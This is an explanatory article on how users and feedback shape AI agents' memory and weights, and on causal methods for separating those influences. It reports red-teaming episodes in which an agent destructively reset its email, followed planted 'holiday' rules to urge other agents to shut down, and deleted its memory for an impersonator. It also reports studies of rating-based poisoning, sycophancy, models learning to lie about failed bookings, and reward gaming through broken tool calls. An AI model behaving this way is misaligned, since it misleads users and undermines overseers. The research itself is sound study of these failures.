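Replicas and test questions leave out much of what happens when many people deal with the same agent for days. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and connected them to Discord, a group chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could edit their own memory and standing instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers messaged them to look for weaknesses. In several episodes, one exchange affected what an agent did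 later.

The longest chain of effects began when a researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret. She later persuaded Ash to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email set-up, but the email stayed on the provider's server. The next day, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published its version of the events on Moltbook, where another agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. The researcher had thus affected an agent she had never written to. The owner's request also contributed, because without it the story might have stayed in Ash's notes.

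Ash had also published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained that this violated his privacy. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name, but Alex rejected this and every later offer. Ash deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory and finally agreed to leave the Discord server. After more than an hour, Ash's owner told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it could kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

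Ash's promise to leave was an immediate effect, and a single message from the owner ended it. The deletions removed information that Ash would otherwise have had in later sessions, but until then the names were still in its context window. A second researcher noticed that Ash had admitted in a private conversation to knowing Alex, after claiming that the record was gone.

We can't tell whether an hour of guilt wore Ash down, because there was no copy of Ash that received only the last request. Ash might have agreed to leave if Alex had asked for that first. Ash also had something real to apologise for, so an agent that hadn't named anyone might have refused.

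In another episode, a researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the Discord server with him. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the text. He later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave unusually. When he asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash followed the new rules and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

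The link carried the researcher's influence into later sessions, but the linked text had changed since Ash saved the link, so a copy of Ash's memory would not contain the instructions Ash followed. The reminder complicates this further because it was a new message from the same person. To find out what the stored link contributed, the team could have given the document and the reminder to an agent that had not helped write the document. If that agent had also obeyed, the earlier collaboration may not have mattered.

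An agent can also lose its caution towards a user. After a researcher repeatedly asked for information about other people, Ash became suspicious and refused to cooperate. The researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, but Ash noticed that the account's ID hadn't changed. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. In the new channel, Ash couldn't see the earlier exchange and accepted him as its owner. On his instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and character.

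The suspicion seems to have lasted only as long as Ash could see the messages that caused it. However, several other researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an owner, so the successful attempt may also have been better worded or luckier. Deleting the files also removed the traces that everyone else had left in Ash's memory, which matters for any later investigation.

A request can also start an activity that continues by itself. One researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a set of rules for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash. The researcher started the exchange but doesn't seem to have suggested the rules. Claudius and Seymour Cash talked all night without any such request from a customer, so two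 connected agents may sometimes keep talking with little prompting.

The idea for this test came from an earlier false alarm. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their worried owner shut Flux down. It later turned out that a user had kept the conversation going by stepping in every few messages to make them write more.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not estimate how often they do. They also didn't record every failed attempt, so the published episodes can't show how long a typical user's influence lasts. The episodes weren't independent, either. Many of them involve Ash, which met several researchers within the same two weeks. A researcher other than Alex also got an apology from Ash by accusing it of breaching privacy. If Ash made a note of this before its dispute with Alex, the note may have made it quicker to give in to Alex.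 The team also upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, during the study, so a difference between an agent's earlier and later behaviour could come from the new software.

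## What happens when people's reactions are used for training?

Ash's owner could have read its notes and deleted anything a stranger had put there. Once a developer trains a model on people's reactions, one person's influence is harder to remove because it is in the model's weights.

### From a reaction to new weights

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

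People can score a model's output with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but they can also give feedback without meaning to. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains a model called Tab on whether programmers accept the code it suggests. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions would have stayed about the same ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion.

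A complaint can provide more detail than a rating. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, doesn't get one, and replies "I said YES or NO only." The method checks how likely the model would have been to write each token of its answer if it had already seen the complaint. In simplified form, the training signal for token $y_i$ is

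$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability of writing the token, $x$ is the text before it, and $o$ is the complaint. Suppose the answer began with "Water", which had a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.02 with it. $A_i$ is then about −3.4, so training makes that opening less likely. The user has corrected the model without rating anything or writing a better answer.

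If an agent only noted a user's complaint about long answers in its memory, it might answer that user more briefly next time. If the complaint is used to change the agent's weights, its answers to people who never complained can also get shorter. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows how someone could exploit this. An attacker gets a model to produce a chosen statement some of the time and gives good ratings only to those responses. A few hundred examples had measurable effects, even when the training data also contained honest feedback. The behaviour also appeared in ordinary conversations without the attacker's instructions.

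### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that on 29 April, free users already had the old version back and paying users were due to get it later that day.

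OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, with one default personality. In its second account, OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

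In a simple version of this, the total score for a response is

$$R = (1-w)P + wU$$

where $P$ is the score from the main signal, $U$ is the score from users, and $w$ is the weight given to users. Suppose a candid answer scores 7 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 5 and 8. If $w$ is 0.2, the candid answer wins by 6.6 to 5.6. If $w$ is 0.5, the flattering one wins by 6.5 to 6. The developer can therefore make a model more flattering by changing $w$, even if users like flattery no more than before.

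But OpenAI doesn't blame the thumbs data alone. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. Suppose the candid answer starts 2 points ahead of the flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.8. Any two changes would leave the candid answer 0.4 ahead, but all three would put the flattering answer 0.4 ahead. Removing only the thumbs signal would then stop the flattery and make the signal look like the cause, but so would removing either of the other changes. To find out how the changes worked together, OpenAI would have to train a version with each combination, or eight versions for three changes. Neither account reports such a comparison.

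OpenAI also says that users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. To check this, researchers could give the old and new versions of the model the same questions, with and without a user's stored memories. If the memories increased flattery only in the new version, the cause would be the combination of the new weights and the stored memories.

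Users' reactions affected the new version's weights through training and also influenced OpenAI's decision to release it. Before launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users who try a new version with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, before it reversed the update.

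As with xAI's rebuild of Grok, nobody could tell from any improvement after the rollback which change had mattered. The rollback may also have left traces of the update. If ChatGPT saved a flattering description of a user that weekend, the older model could still have read it.

### What did people teach Tay and BlenderBot?

Microsoft's Tay is a well-known early example of a chatbot that people turned racist, but it's unclear how much Tay learned. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and it was posting offensive messages within a day. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning". Tay's website claimed that it got smarter the more people chatted with it, as quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

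Microsoft's Peter Lee said Tay's behaviour resulted from a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but he didn't say how the attack worked, according to PCWorld. Many people believed that when users told Tay to "repeat after me", it both repeated the phrase and learned it. Repeating a phrase on request is an immediate effect that requires no learning. If Tay later used the phrase with someone who hadn't asked for it, the effect had carried over, but possibly through stored text rather than a change to the model's weights.

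Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could rate each message, and the bot kept text memories of what they told it. The title of the *BlenderBot 3* paper (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that "continually learns", but according to a footnote, the model is trained in large batches and not while it is in use. So if the bot's behaviour changed during a conversation, new weights weren't the reason.

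In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of the conversations. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% met that threshold. About 31% of users rated at least one message, but the ratings were noisy. Paid raters thought 53% of the messages users had marked as nonsensical were good.

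The researchers then compared ways of training a smaller version of the bot on this data. A separate model scored the results:

| Data added to public dialogue data | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| None | 82.9% |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% |
| Everything the bot wrote | 84.2% |
| Bot replies with users' own ratings | 85.1% |
| Bot replies rated by a model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% |
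| Bot replies rated by a model also trained on paid raters' judgements and safety data | 90.4% |

The bot got worse when it was trained to imitate users but improved when it learned from their ratings, especially after another model had reduced the noise in those ratings. This last result is partly circular, because the same model rated the training data and scored the outcome. But in a later evaluation of the full-size bot, 94.4% of the retrained version's replies counted as good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Paid raters also contributed to this improvement, so not all of the human influence came from users.

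Meta also studied how to learn from helpful users without learning from trolls. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trained a classifier on simulated users' labels of messages as safe or unsafe. The classifier's error rate was 4% when all users were helpful and 31% when half were trolls who reversed most of their labels. Filtering out suspicious users and labels reduced the 31% to 12%. But when trolls wrote only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe, the same filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%.

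### Training a model only to please its users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen if a developer kept training a model on user approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Simulated users gave its responses a thumbs up or down, the researchers trained it on these ratings, and the users then rated the new version's responses.

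In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In another, it learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs or theft. Such behaviour emerged within a few rounds.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting reward harmful encouragement, and described those users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't say who was gullible. The feedback changed weights used for every user, but the harmful behaviour appeared mainly with users like those who had rewarded it. Standard tests for sycophancy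 and toxicity often detected no difference.

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. With this filter, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking instead. Adding safety data had little effect even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The users were other language models, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour.

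### Agents that learn while people use them

More recent work has shortened the time between a user's reaction and a new version of the model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on users' conversations and written feedback, but used a fixed set of data and left continuous updates for later. Cursor now turns users' responses to Composer, its coding agent, into reward signals and can release an improved version every five hours.

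At that rate, an agent that ran for a week could receive more than 30 new sets of weights. Its messages and notes might not show this, so an investigator would also need a record of which version was running at each step. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% with this training. But the model also learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls and asking unnecessary questions. A user who was asked one of those questions might think the agent had become more careful about their project, when other users' reactions had taught it to delay.

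In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that ran an OpenClaw agent while simulated users worked with it. A second model used each user's next message to rate the agent's last action, and turned corrections into hints for training. The system updated the first model's weights after every 16 samples.

The three users were a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The first message of each session didn't mention these preferences, so a suitable first reply meant something had carried over from earlier sessions. The researchers counted the sessions until the start of the first run of three in which the agent's first reply satisfied the user's preferences.

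When each user had a separate agent, this took an average of 15.0 sessions with weight training and 15.1 with either of two memory systems that did not change the weights. An observer could hardly have told from the agent's behaviour which method it used. Starting a session without the stored memories would show the difference, because only the agents that relied on memory would lose the preferences.

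When all three users shared one model, weight training took only 10.3 sessions, while the memory systems improved little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three users' preferences are related, so learning one set helps with the others. The shared model may also have learned faster because it received feedback from three people. The comparison doesn't show how the training would affect someone who gave no feedback, since all three users gave some. Adding a fourth user who gives none would test this.

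### Separating the people from the learning

In the notation used earlier, training makes the weights $W$ change over time:

$$F_n = h(b_n)$$

$$W_{n+1} = u(W_n, F_n)$$

People respond to the agent's behaviour $b_n$ with feedback $F_n$, and training uses this feedback to update the weights. Human influence and learning are therefore successive steps in one causal chain, like Ada's request and the agent's note about it. Researchers can interrupt the chain at different points to see what each step contributes.

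Suppose an agent gives flattering answers to 15% of a fixed set of test questions. Researchers make three copies, let each gather notes from the same conversations, and test them again a month later. The results here are invented:

| Copy | What happens to its weights | Flattering answers after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | They stay the same | 20% |
| Shuffled feedback | Training uses the same replies, but with the ratings randomly reassigned | 26% |
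| Real feedback | Training uses each reply's actual rating | 45% |

The frozen copy's rise of 5 points probably comes from its notes or context, since it wasn't trained. The next 6 points come from training that ignores which replies people liked. People's preferences explain the last 19 points, which come from the match between replies and ratings.

Shuffling doesn't remove all human influence from training. People still chose the subjects of the conversations, and the share of positive ratings stays the same. If most ratings are positive, training on shuffled ratings may strengthen whatever the agent already tended to do. In a rough comparison from Ju and colleagues' classifier, the error rate was 16% when half the users gave mostly random labels, about half the rate with trolls who reversed their labels. This suggests that what the trolls taught mattered, though random labels are also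 right some of the time.

Researchers could also train copies of an agent on feedback from different groups. One copy of the OpenClaw agent might learn only from the student and another only from the teacher. Both would then do the same tasks for someone who had trained neither. If only the student's copy avoided bold text and numbered lists, the student's feedback would probably be the cause. Training two more copies on random halves of one group's feedback would show how much copies differ by chance.

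These comparisons are simplest with recorded feedback, because every copy can learn from the same replies. But in a live service, people react to the agent as it changes. Williams and colleagues' model had to start lying about bookings before users could reward it for lying, so recorded reactions to the original model would contain few ratings that rewarded lying. To include this feedback loop, researchers would have to let each copy interact with its own randomly assigned users.

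## Can copying an agent and replaying its history isolate the human part?

Researchers can come close to rerunning an agent's history with something changed. They can save its standing instructions, memory and current context, then make copies and run them under different conditions. For example, they can delete a note from one copy and give another copy a different agent's memory. But they can't copy the people the agent talks to, so rerunning a conversation is much harder than rerunning the agent with different notes.

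### Separating today's customers from the agent's memory

Suppose a shop agent has dealt with the public for a month and now grants half of all requests for discounts. Researchers want to know how much of this comes from its current customers and how much from its notes. They make copies that have either the month's memory or a blank one. Some copies serve neutral customers, who ask for a discount once, and others serve pushy customers, who argue if the agent refuses. These are the (invented) shares of requests that the copies grant:

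| | Neutral customers | Pushy customers |
|---|---|---|
| Blank memory | 5% | 25% |
| Memory from the month with people | 15% | 50% |

With a blank memory, pushy customers raise the rate from 5% to 25%, so their immediate effect is 20 percentage points. With neutral customers, the memory raises the rate from 5% to 15%, an effect of 10 points. If these effects simply added up, the copy with both would grant $5 + 20 + 10 = 35\%$ of requests. It grants 50%, and the extra 15 points are called the interaction:

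$$50 - 25 - 15 + 5 = 15$$

The interaction can't be attributed to the pushy customers or the memory alone, because removing either one removes it. Replacing the pushy customers with neutral ones lowers the rate by 35 points, from 50% to 15%, and erasing the memory lowers it by 25 points, from 50% to 25%. These reductions add up to 60 points, although the difference between 50% and the original 5% is only 45, because both reductions include the 15-point interaction. For example, the agent may have written a note that customers who argue usually have a good reason, which would have little effect until a customer argued.

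*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides shared effects using the Shapley value, which averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could come. In this example, the customers would get the average of 20 and 35 points, or 27.5, and the memory would get 17.5. This is a fair way to divide blame if someone has to, but the customers' share includes 7.5 points of the interaction, none of which would remain without the memory.

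The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Pushy customers multiply the blank copy's rate by five, and the memory multiplies it by three. If the effects multiplied, the copy with both would grant 75% of requests. If they added, it would grant 35%. The actual rate of 50% is therefore less than expected on the first scale and more than expected on the second, so anyone reporting an interaction should give all four rates.

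Some of the 10 points attributed to memory may come from the agent's own change. To measure how much, the researchers run another copy for a month without human messages, then place its memory in a fresh copy that serves neutral customers. The fresh copy grants 8% of requests, so 3 of the 10 points come from the agent's own change and the other 7 from people's earlier influence.

They can divide the interaction in the same way by testing the copy with the people-free memory on pushy customers. If that copy grants 32%, its interaction is $32 - 25 - 8 + 5 = 4$ points. The other 11 of the original 15 points depend on what people contributed to the notes.

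### What researchers have found by swapping memories

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues show how much an agent can write into its memory without talking to anyone. They put 13 identical agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring, gave them no task, and left them for 30 hours. The program cleared the context window every hour, so the agents kept only their files. The researchers then compared them with 13 otherwise identical agents with blank memories.

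Given an hour to build towers five blocks high, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the 13 blank ones. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, and the blank ones 3.5. All the agents had the same weights, so the notes must account for any difference beyond chance. The people-free month in the shop example is therefore worth running, because its effect could be much larger than 3 points. (The island agents still had standing instructions, which described them as curious and easily bored.)

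Cloos and colleagues then deleted single items from the agents' notes. The island starts with enough blocks for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. When they deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on three other tasks didn't change. Another agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and had to throw them. Without that note, it built taller towers. No person had misled this agent, so a false belief about customers in a shop agent's notes wouldn't prove that a customer had planted it.

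Erasing a note can also make an agent return to a different habit. One agent had discovered that blocks fly higher if it throws them in mid-jump. Without this note, it took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the highest point. In another task, however, it got more objects onto that point without the note, probably because it went back to carrying them. Similarly, a shop agent that loses its note about discounts might start offering refunds.

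A memory transplant tests the effect of an agent's whole memory at once. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of 50 agents, each with a fixed character description and a memory it wrote itself. At set times, they copied the agents and tested the copies outside the network, so the tests couldn't affect the originals. In a separate run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian character and swapped its memory or its character description with those of 20 ordinary agents. Either swap moved the recipient's answers on personality tests about 60% of the way towards the donor's.

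The two figures can't be separate shares of one whole, since they add up to 120%. An agent's character affects what it writes down, so its memory probably carries some of that character. In the shop, the researchers should therefore give the transplanted memory to a copy with the instructions the agent had when it wrote the notes. The 60% may not hold for less extreme agents, because all 20 swaps used the same authoritarian donor and the same model. Alisch and colleagues also restarted the network after two agents had exchanged states, and each agent behaved like its donor from its next turn. But they had moved the recent conversation along with the memory, so the notes alone might not have been enough to produce that behaviour.

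Blanking an agent's memory also shortens its prompt, so a blank memory isn't always the best comparison. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) split each run into three copies, which continued with their own notes, blank notes, or notes of the same length from a different task. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 points and mismatched notes by 11.5, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the benefit of the original notes. For the shop, the equivalent would be notes from an agent whose customers never asked for discounts.

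### Notes the agent never reads

Erasing a note can appear to have no effect even if the note matters, because the agent may never look it up during the test. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) found this problem for 54% of the memories needed to answer questions in one benchmark and 67% in another.

They write the average effect of a memory $m$ as a product:

$$U(m) = P(\text{the agent retrieves } m) \times U_R(m)$$

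$U_R(m)$ is the note's effect when the agent reads it. Suppose a note about rewarding regulars raises the discount rate by 30 points when read, but the agent retrieves it for only one request in ten, so its average effect is 3 points. If the agent doesn't retrieve it for any of the test requests, researchers will measure zero effect. Behnam and Wang solve this by reserving a few places in the context window for randomly chosen notes, so that researchers can measure each note's effect when the agent reads it. Researchers would still need the shop's logs to find out how often the agent retrieves the note for ordinary customers.

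Showing that the memory matters also doesn't identify which part of the month was responsible. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) change one relationship in an agent's recorded history and let the agent's memory system build new notes from the altered record. In one test, a model chose between strategies after reading their past scores. Its choices changed when the researchers swapped the scores between strategies, but not when they moved each strategy and its score together to another place in the record.

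In the shop, the history might show customers praising the agent after discounts and complaining after refusals. Researchers could swap these reactions and rebuild the agent's notes. If the copy with the new notes grants fewer discounts, the customers' approval helped make the agent lenient. If nothing changes, the agent may have become lenient because of how often people asked for discounts.

### When the next message no longer fits

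These tests work because a note stays the same whatever the copy does, but a customer's replies depend on what the agent says. Suppose the original agent gave a customer 10% off, and she replied, "Thanks! Can my colleague have that too?" Researchers then erase the memory from a copy and replay the conversation. The copy refuses the discount, but the next recorded message is still her thanks for it. The copy may correct her or assume that it must have agreed. Neither response shows how it would have handled her if she had responded to the refusal by, say, arguing or going elsewhere.

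The same problem affects the replay by Lu and colleagues, in which Qwen was less flattering after they limited its activations. The user's later messages were responses to the original, more flattering replies. A real user who got the new, more cautious replies might have dropped the subject earlier or pushed harder.

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models, in yoked control experiments on pairs of animals. One animal in each pair gets a consequence, such as food, when it makes a certain response, and its partner gets the same consequence at the same time regardless of what it does. Any difference between the two groups is supposed to show the effect of controlling the consequence. A replayed copy is like the partner, because it receives the messages sent to the original no matter what it says.

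In 1964, the psychologist Russell Church pointed out that random differences between paired animals can produce a systematic difference between the groups. This happens because a consequence affects animals differently from moment to moment, while its timing depends on only one animal in each pair. Copying an agent removes lasting differences between the original and the copy, but chance differences between their replies remain and are enough to cause the same bias.

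In an invented example, an agent's first reply to a request for a discount is hesitant half the time and firm half the time. Customers always argue after a hesitant reply and never after a firm one. Arguing gets a discount in 60% of cases after a hesitant reply and would get one in 20% after a firm reply. The agent never gives a discount without an argument, so the original agent gives one in $0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$ of its conversations.

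A replayed copy receives the same arguments in the same conversations, but its first reply is hesitant in only half of them. Arguing therefore works 40% of the time, and the copy gives a discount in $0.5 \times 0.4 = 20\%$ of conversations. The original seems 10 points more lenient, although both have the same weights, memory and messages. Running more replays would not correct this error, but it would make researchers more confident in the result.

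### Single replies, simulated users or new people

There are three main ways to deal with the mismatch:

| Method | What the copy responds to | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one reply at a time | The recorded conversation up to that point | How a change affects the next reply | It misses effects that build up over a conversation |
| Simulated users | Messages that a language model writes in response to the copy | How whole conversations would go, over many runs | The model may not behave like the real customers |
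| New human participants | Messages that people write in response to the copy | How whole conversations go with real reactions | It is slow and expensive, and new people may differ from the original customers |

To score single replies, researchers show the copy a recorded conversation up to a certain message and collect its next reply. They then discard that reply and repeat the process at the next point using the original record, so every message fits what came before it. But after the first exchange, the copy reads the original agent's replies as if they were its own. If the original agreed to a discount, a copy with its memory erased can see this in the conversation and may continue the pattern, as Arike and colleagues suspected of their investment agents. The test would then understate the effect of erasing the memory. Using only the first reply in each conversation avoids this.

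A small change in one reply can also have large consequences later. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed single documents from a search agent's results and let the agent continue from there. A document's usefulness at a single step did not predict its effect on the whole search. Similarly, a shop agent that answers "Let me check" instead of "No" has conceded nothing, but its reply may prompt ten more messages.

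Simulated users can send those ten messages thousands of times, but they may not write what a person would have written. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or an online shop in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customers, and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

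The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by being more polite, giving more information at once and complaining less. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. When something went wrong, people might call it ridiculous and demand that the agent waive a fee, while the models often suggested trying something else. In a small test, the researchers wrote a prompt to correct these differences. The prompt made some features more human but reduced the overall similarity to people.

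For a shop agent, customers like these would probably be too gentle. A simulator that is equally wrong for every copy might still get the difference between two copies right, but one whose pushy customers barely push will underestimate both the immediate effect and the interaction. Researchers could tell the model to argue harder, but they would need conversations with real customers to know how much harder.

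The choice of simulator can matter as much as the differences that researchers want to measure. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same shopping agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers also had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Some of this difference may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, so a task with no successes could still be possible.

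The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Averaged over levels of difficulty, the success rates with simulated and real customers differed by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. So a simulator checked against office workers in San Francisco may not be a good substitute for customers elsewhere. People in both studies were also playing a role with a set task. Customers who want to save their own money, or journalists who want a good story, may differ from simulated users in other ways.

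New human participants react to what the copy says, so their messages always fit the conversation. Researchers can assign them to copies at random without telling them which memory a copy has. Short conversations are enough to fill in the table of discount rates, because the memory from the month with people already exists. Rebuilding that month under different conditions would take far more work, since each copy would need its own month of customers. The participants would also be new to the agent, while Anthropic's employees had practised on Claudius for months and some had grown bored with it.

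Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the main conclusions still hold. For the shop, the tasks with people should include requests where simulated customers gave up quickly, because real customers might have kept pushing.

### When a lenient agent attracts pushy customers

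Sometimes researchers have only the logs of many shops and can't rerun any of them. The epidemiologist James Robins described the problem they then face in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), which considers workers exposed to a hazard for years. Workers who leave their job are no longer exposed, but they are also more likely to die, because disabled people tend to leave. If earlier exposure makes people leave, then leaving is both a result of past exposure and a cause of lower exposure in future. Similarly, an agent's leniency can be both a result of past customers and a cause of what the next ones do.

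Suppose 200 identical shop agents work for two weeks. In week one, a random 100 get pushy customers and the rest get neutral ones. By the end of that week, 60 of the agents with pushy customers and 20 of the others have become lenient. Customers hear which agents are lenient, so in week two pushy customers go to three quarters of the lenient agents and a quarter of the strict ones. In a test at the end, a strict agent that had neutral customers in week two grants 10% of requests. Being lenient adds 20 percentage points, and having pushy customers in week two adds 10.

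How much higher would the discount rate be if all the agents had pushy customers in both weeks than if they all had neutral ones? With pushy customers throughout, 60% of agents would be lenient and grant 40% of requests, and the rest would grant 20%. With neutral customers throughout, 20% would be lenient and grant 30%, and the rest would grant 10%:

$$(0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 20) - (0.2 \times 30 + 0.8 \times 10) = 32 - 14 = 18$$

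*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook, covers this kind of calculation under the name "g-formula". The two more obvious calculations give wrong answers:

| Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Compare the agents that had pushy customers in both weeks with those that had neutral ones in both | About 25 points |
| Make the same comparison separately among lenient agents and among strict agents | 10 points |
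| Average over the leniency that the first week's customers would produce | 18 points |

The simple comparison gives too high an estimate of customers' influence because lenient agents attracted pushy customers. Of the 55 agents that had pushy customers in both weeks, 45 were lenient. Comparing lenient agents only with each other, and strict ones only with each other, fixes this problem but gives too low an estimate, because it leaves out the leniency that customers caused in week one.

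*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) describes a remedy that gives less likely cases more weight, counting each agent as one divided by the probability that an agent in its state would get the customers it got. The 45 lenient agents count as $45/0.75 = 60$ and the 10 strict ones as $10/0.25 = 40$, which gives the correct average of 32%. The method needs a record of everything that affected both the customers' behaviour and the agent's discounts. If a newspaper article sent hagglers to certain shops and also changed what those agents wrote in their notes, researchers who didn't know about it would still get the wrong answer.

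With copies, researchers can choose the customers in both weeks, so they don't need this correction. But they still have to decide whether to let the customers react to the agent. If the customers in week two stay the same whatever the agent does, pushy customers in week one raise the final discount rate by 8 points. If customers react as they did in the example, the increase is 10 points, because more agents become lenient and attract more pushy customers. A replay of fixed messages leaves out the additional 2 points, even though people caused them. Simulated users or new participants could include them.

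### Identical copies don't behave identically

The 13 agents on the island had the same start but very different histories. Twelve recorded how to jump onto a platform, while the other never recorded it and never stood on a platform. Groups can be more predictable than individual agents. When Alisch and colleagues ran their social network ten times from the same starting point, 32 of 37 overall measures met their standard for stability. But many pairs of agents that kept talking in one run didn't do so in another.

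In the shop example, the memory formed without people should therefore come from several copies. Suppose ten copies each run for a month without human messages, and their memories are then tested with neutral customers. The discount rates might still average 8% but range from 2% to 14%. The 15% from the real memory would be just outside that range, so the 7-point difference would be weak evidence that people influenced the agent. Nobody can rerun the real month to see how much its discount rate would have varied.

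Each rate also needs enough test requests. If researchers make $n$ independent requests in each of the four main conditions, the margin of error for the interaction, at the usual 95% level, is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sum p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of requests granted in each condition. With 100 requests per condition, the margin is about 15 points, as large as the interaction itself. With 400, it is about 8. For the 3 points of self-generated change, the margin falls below 3 only after more than 500 requests per condition.

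Running each condition more than once shows how much of a difference is due to chance. Xu and colleagues ask the model each question twice under each condition. They then subtract how often its answers differ within a condition from how often they differ between conditions. If two copies with different memories disagree on 35% of requests, but each disagrees with itself on 20%, only 15 percentage points are evidence that the memories matter.

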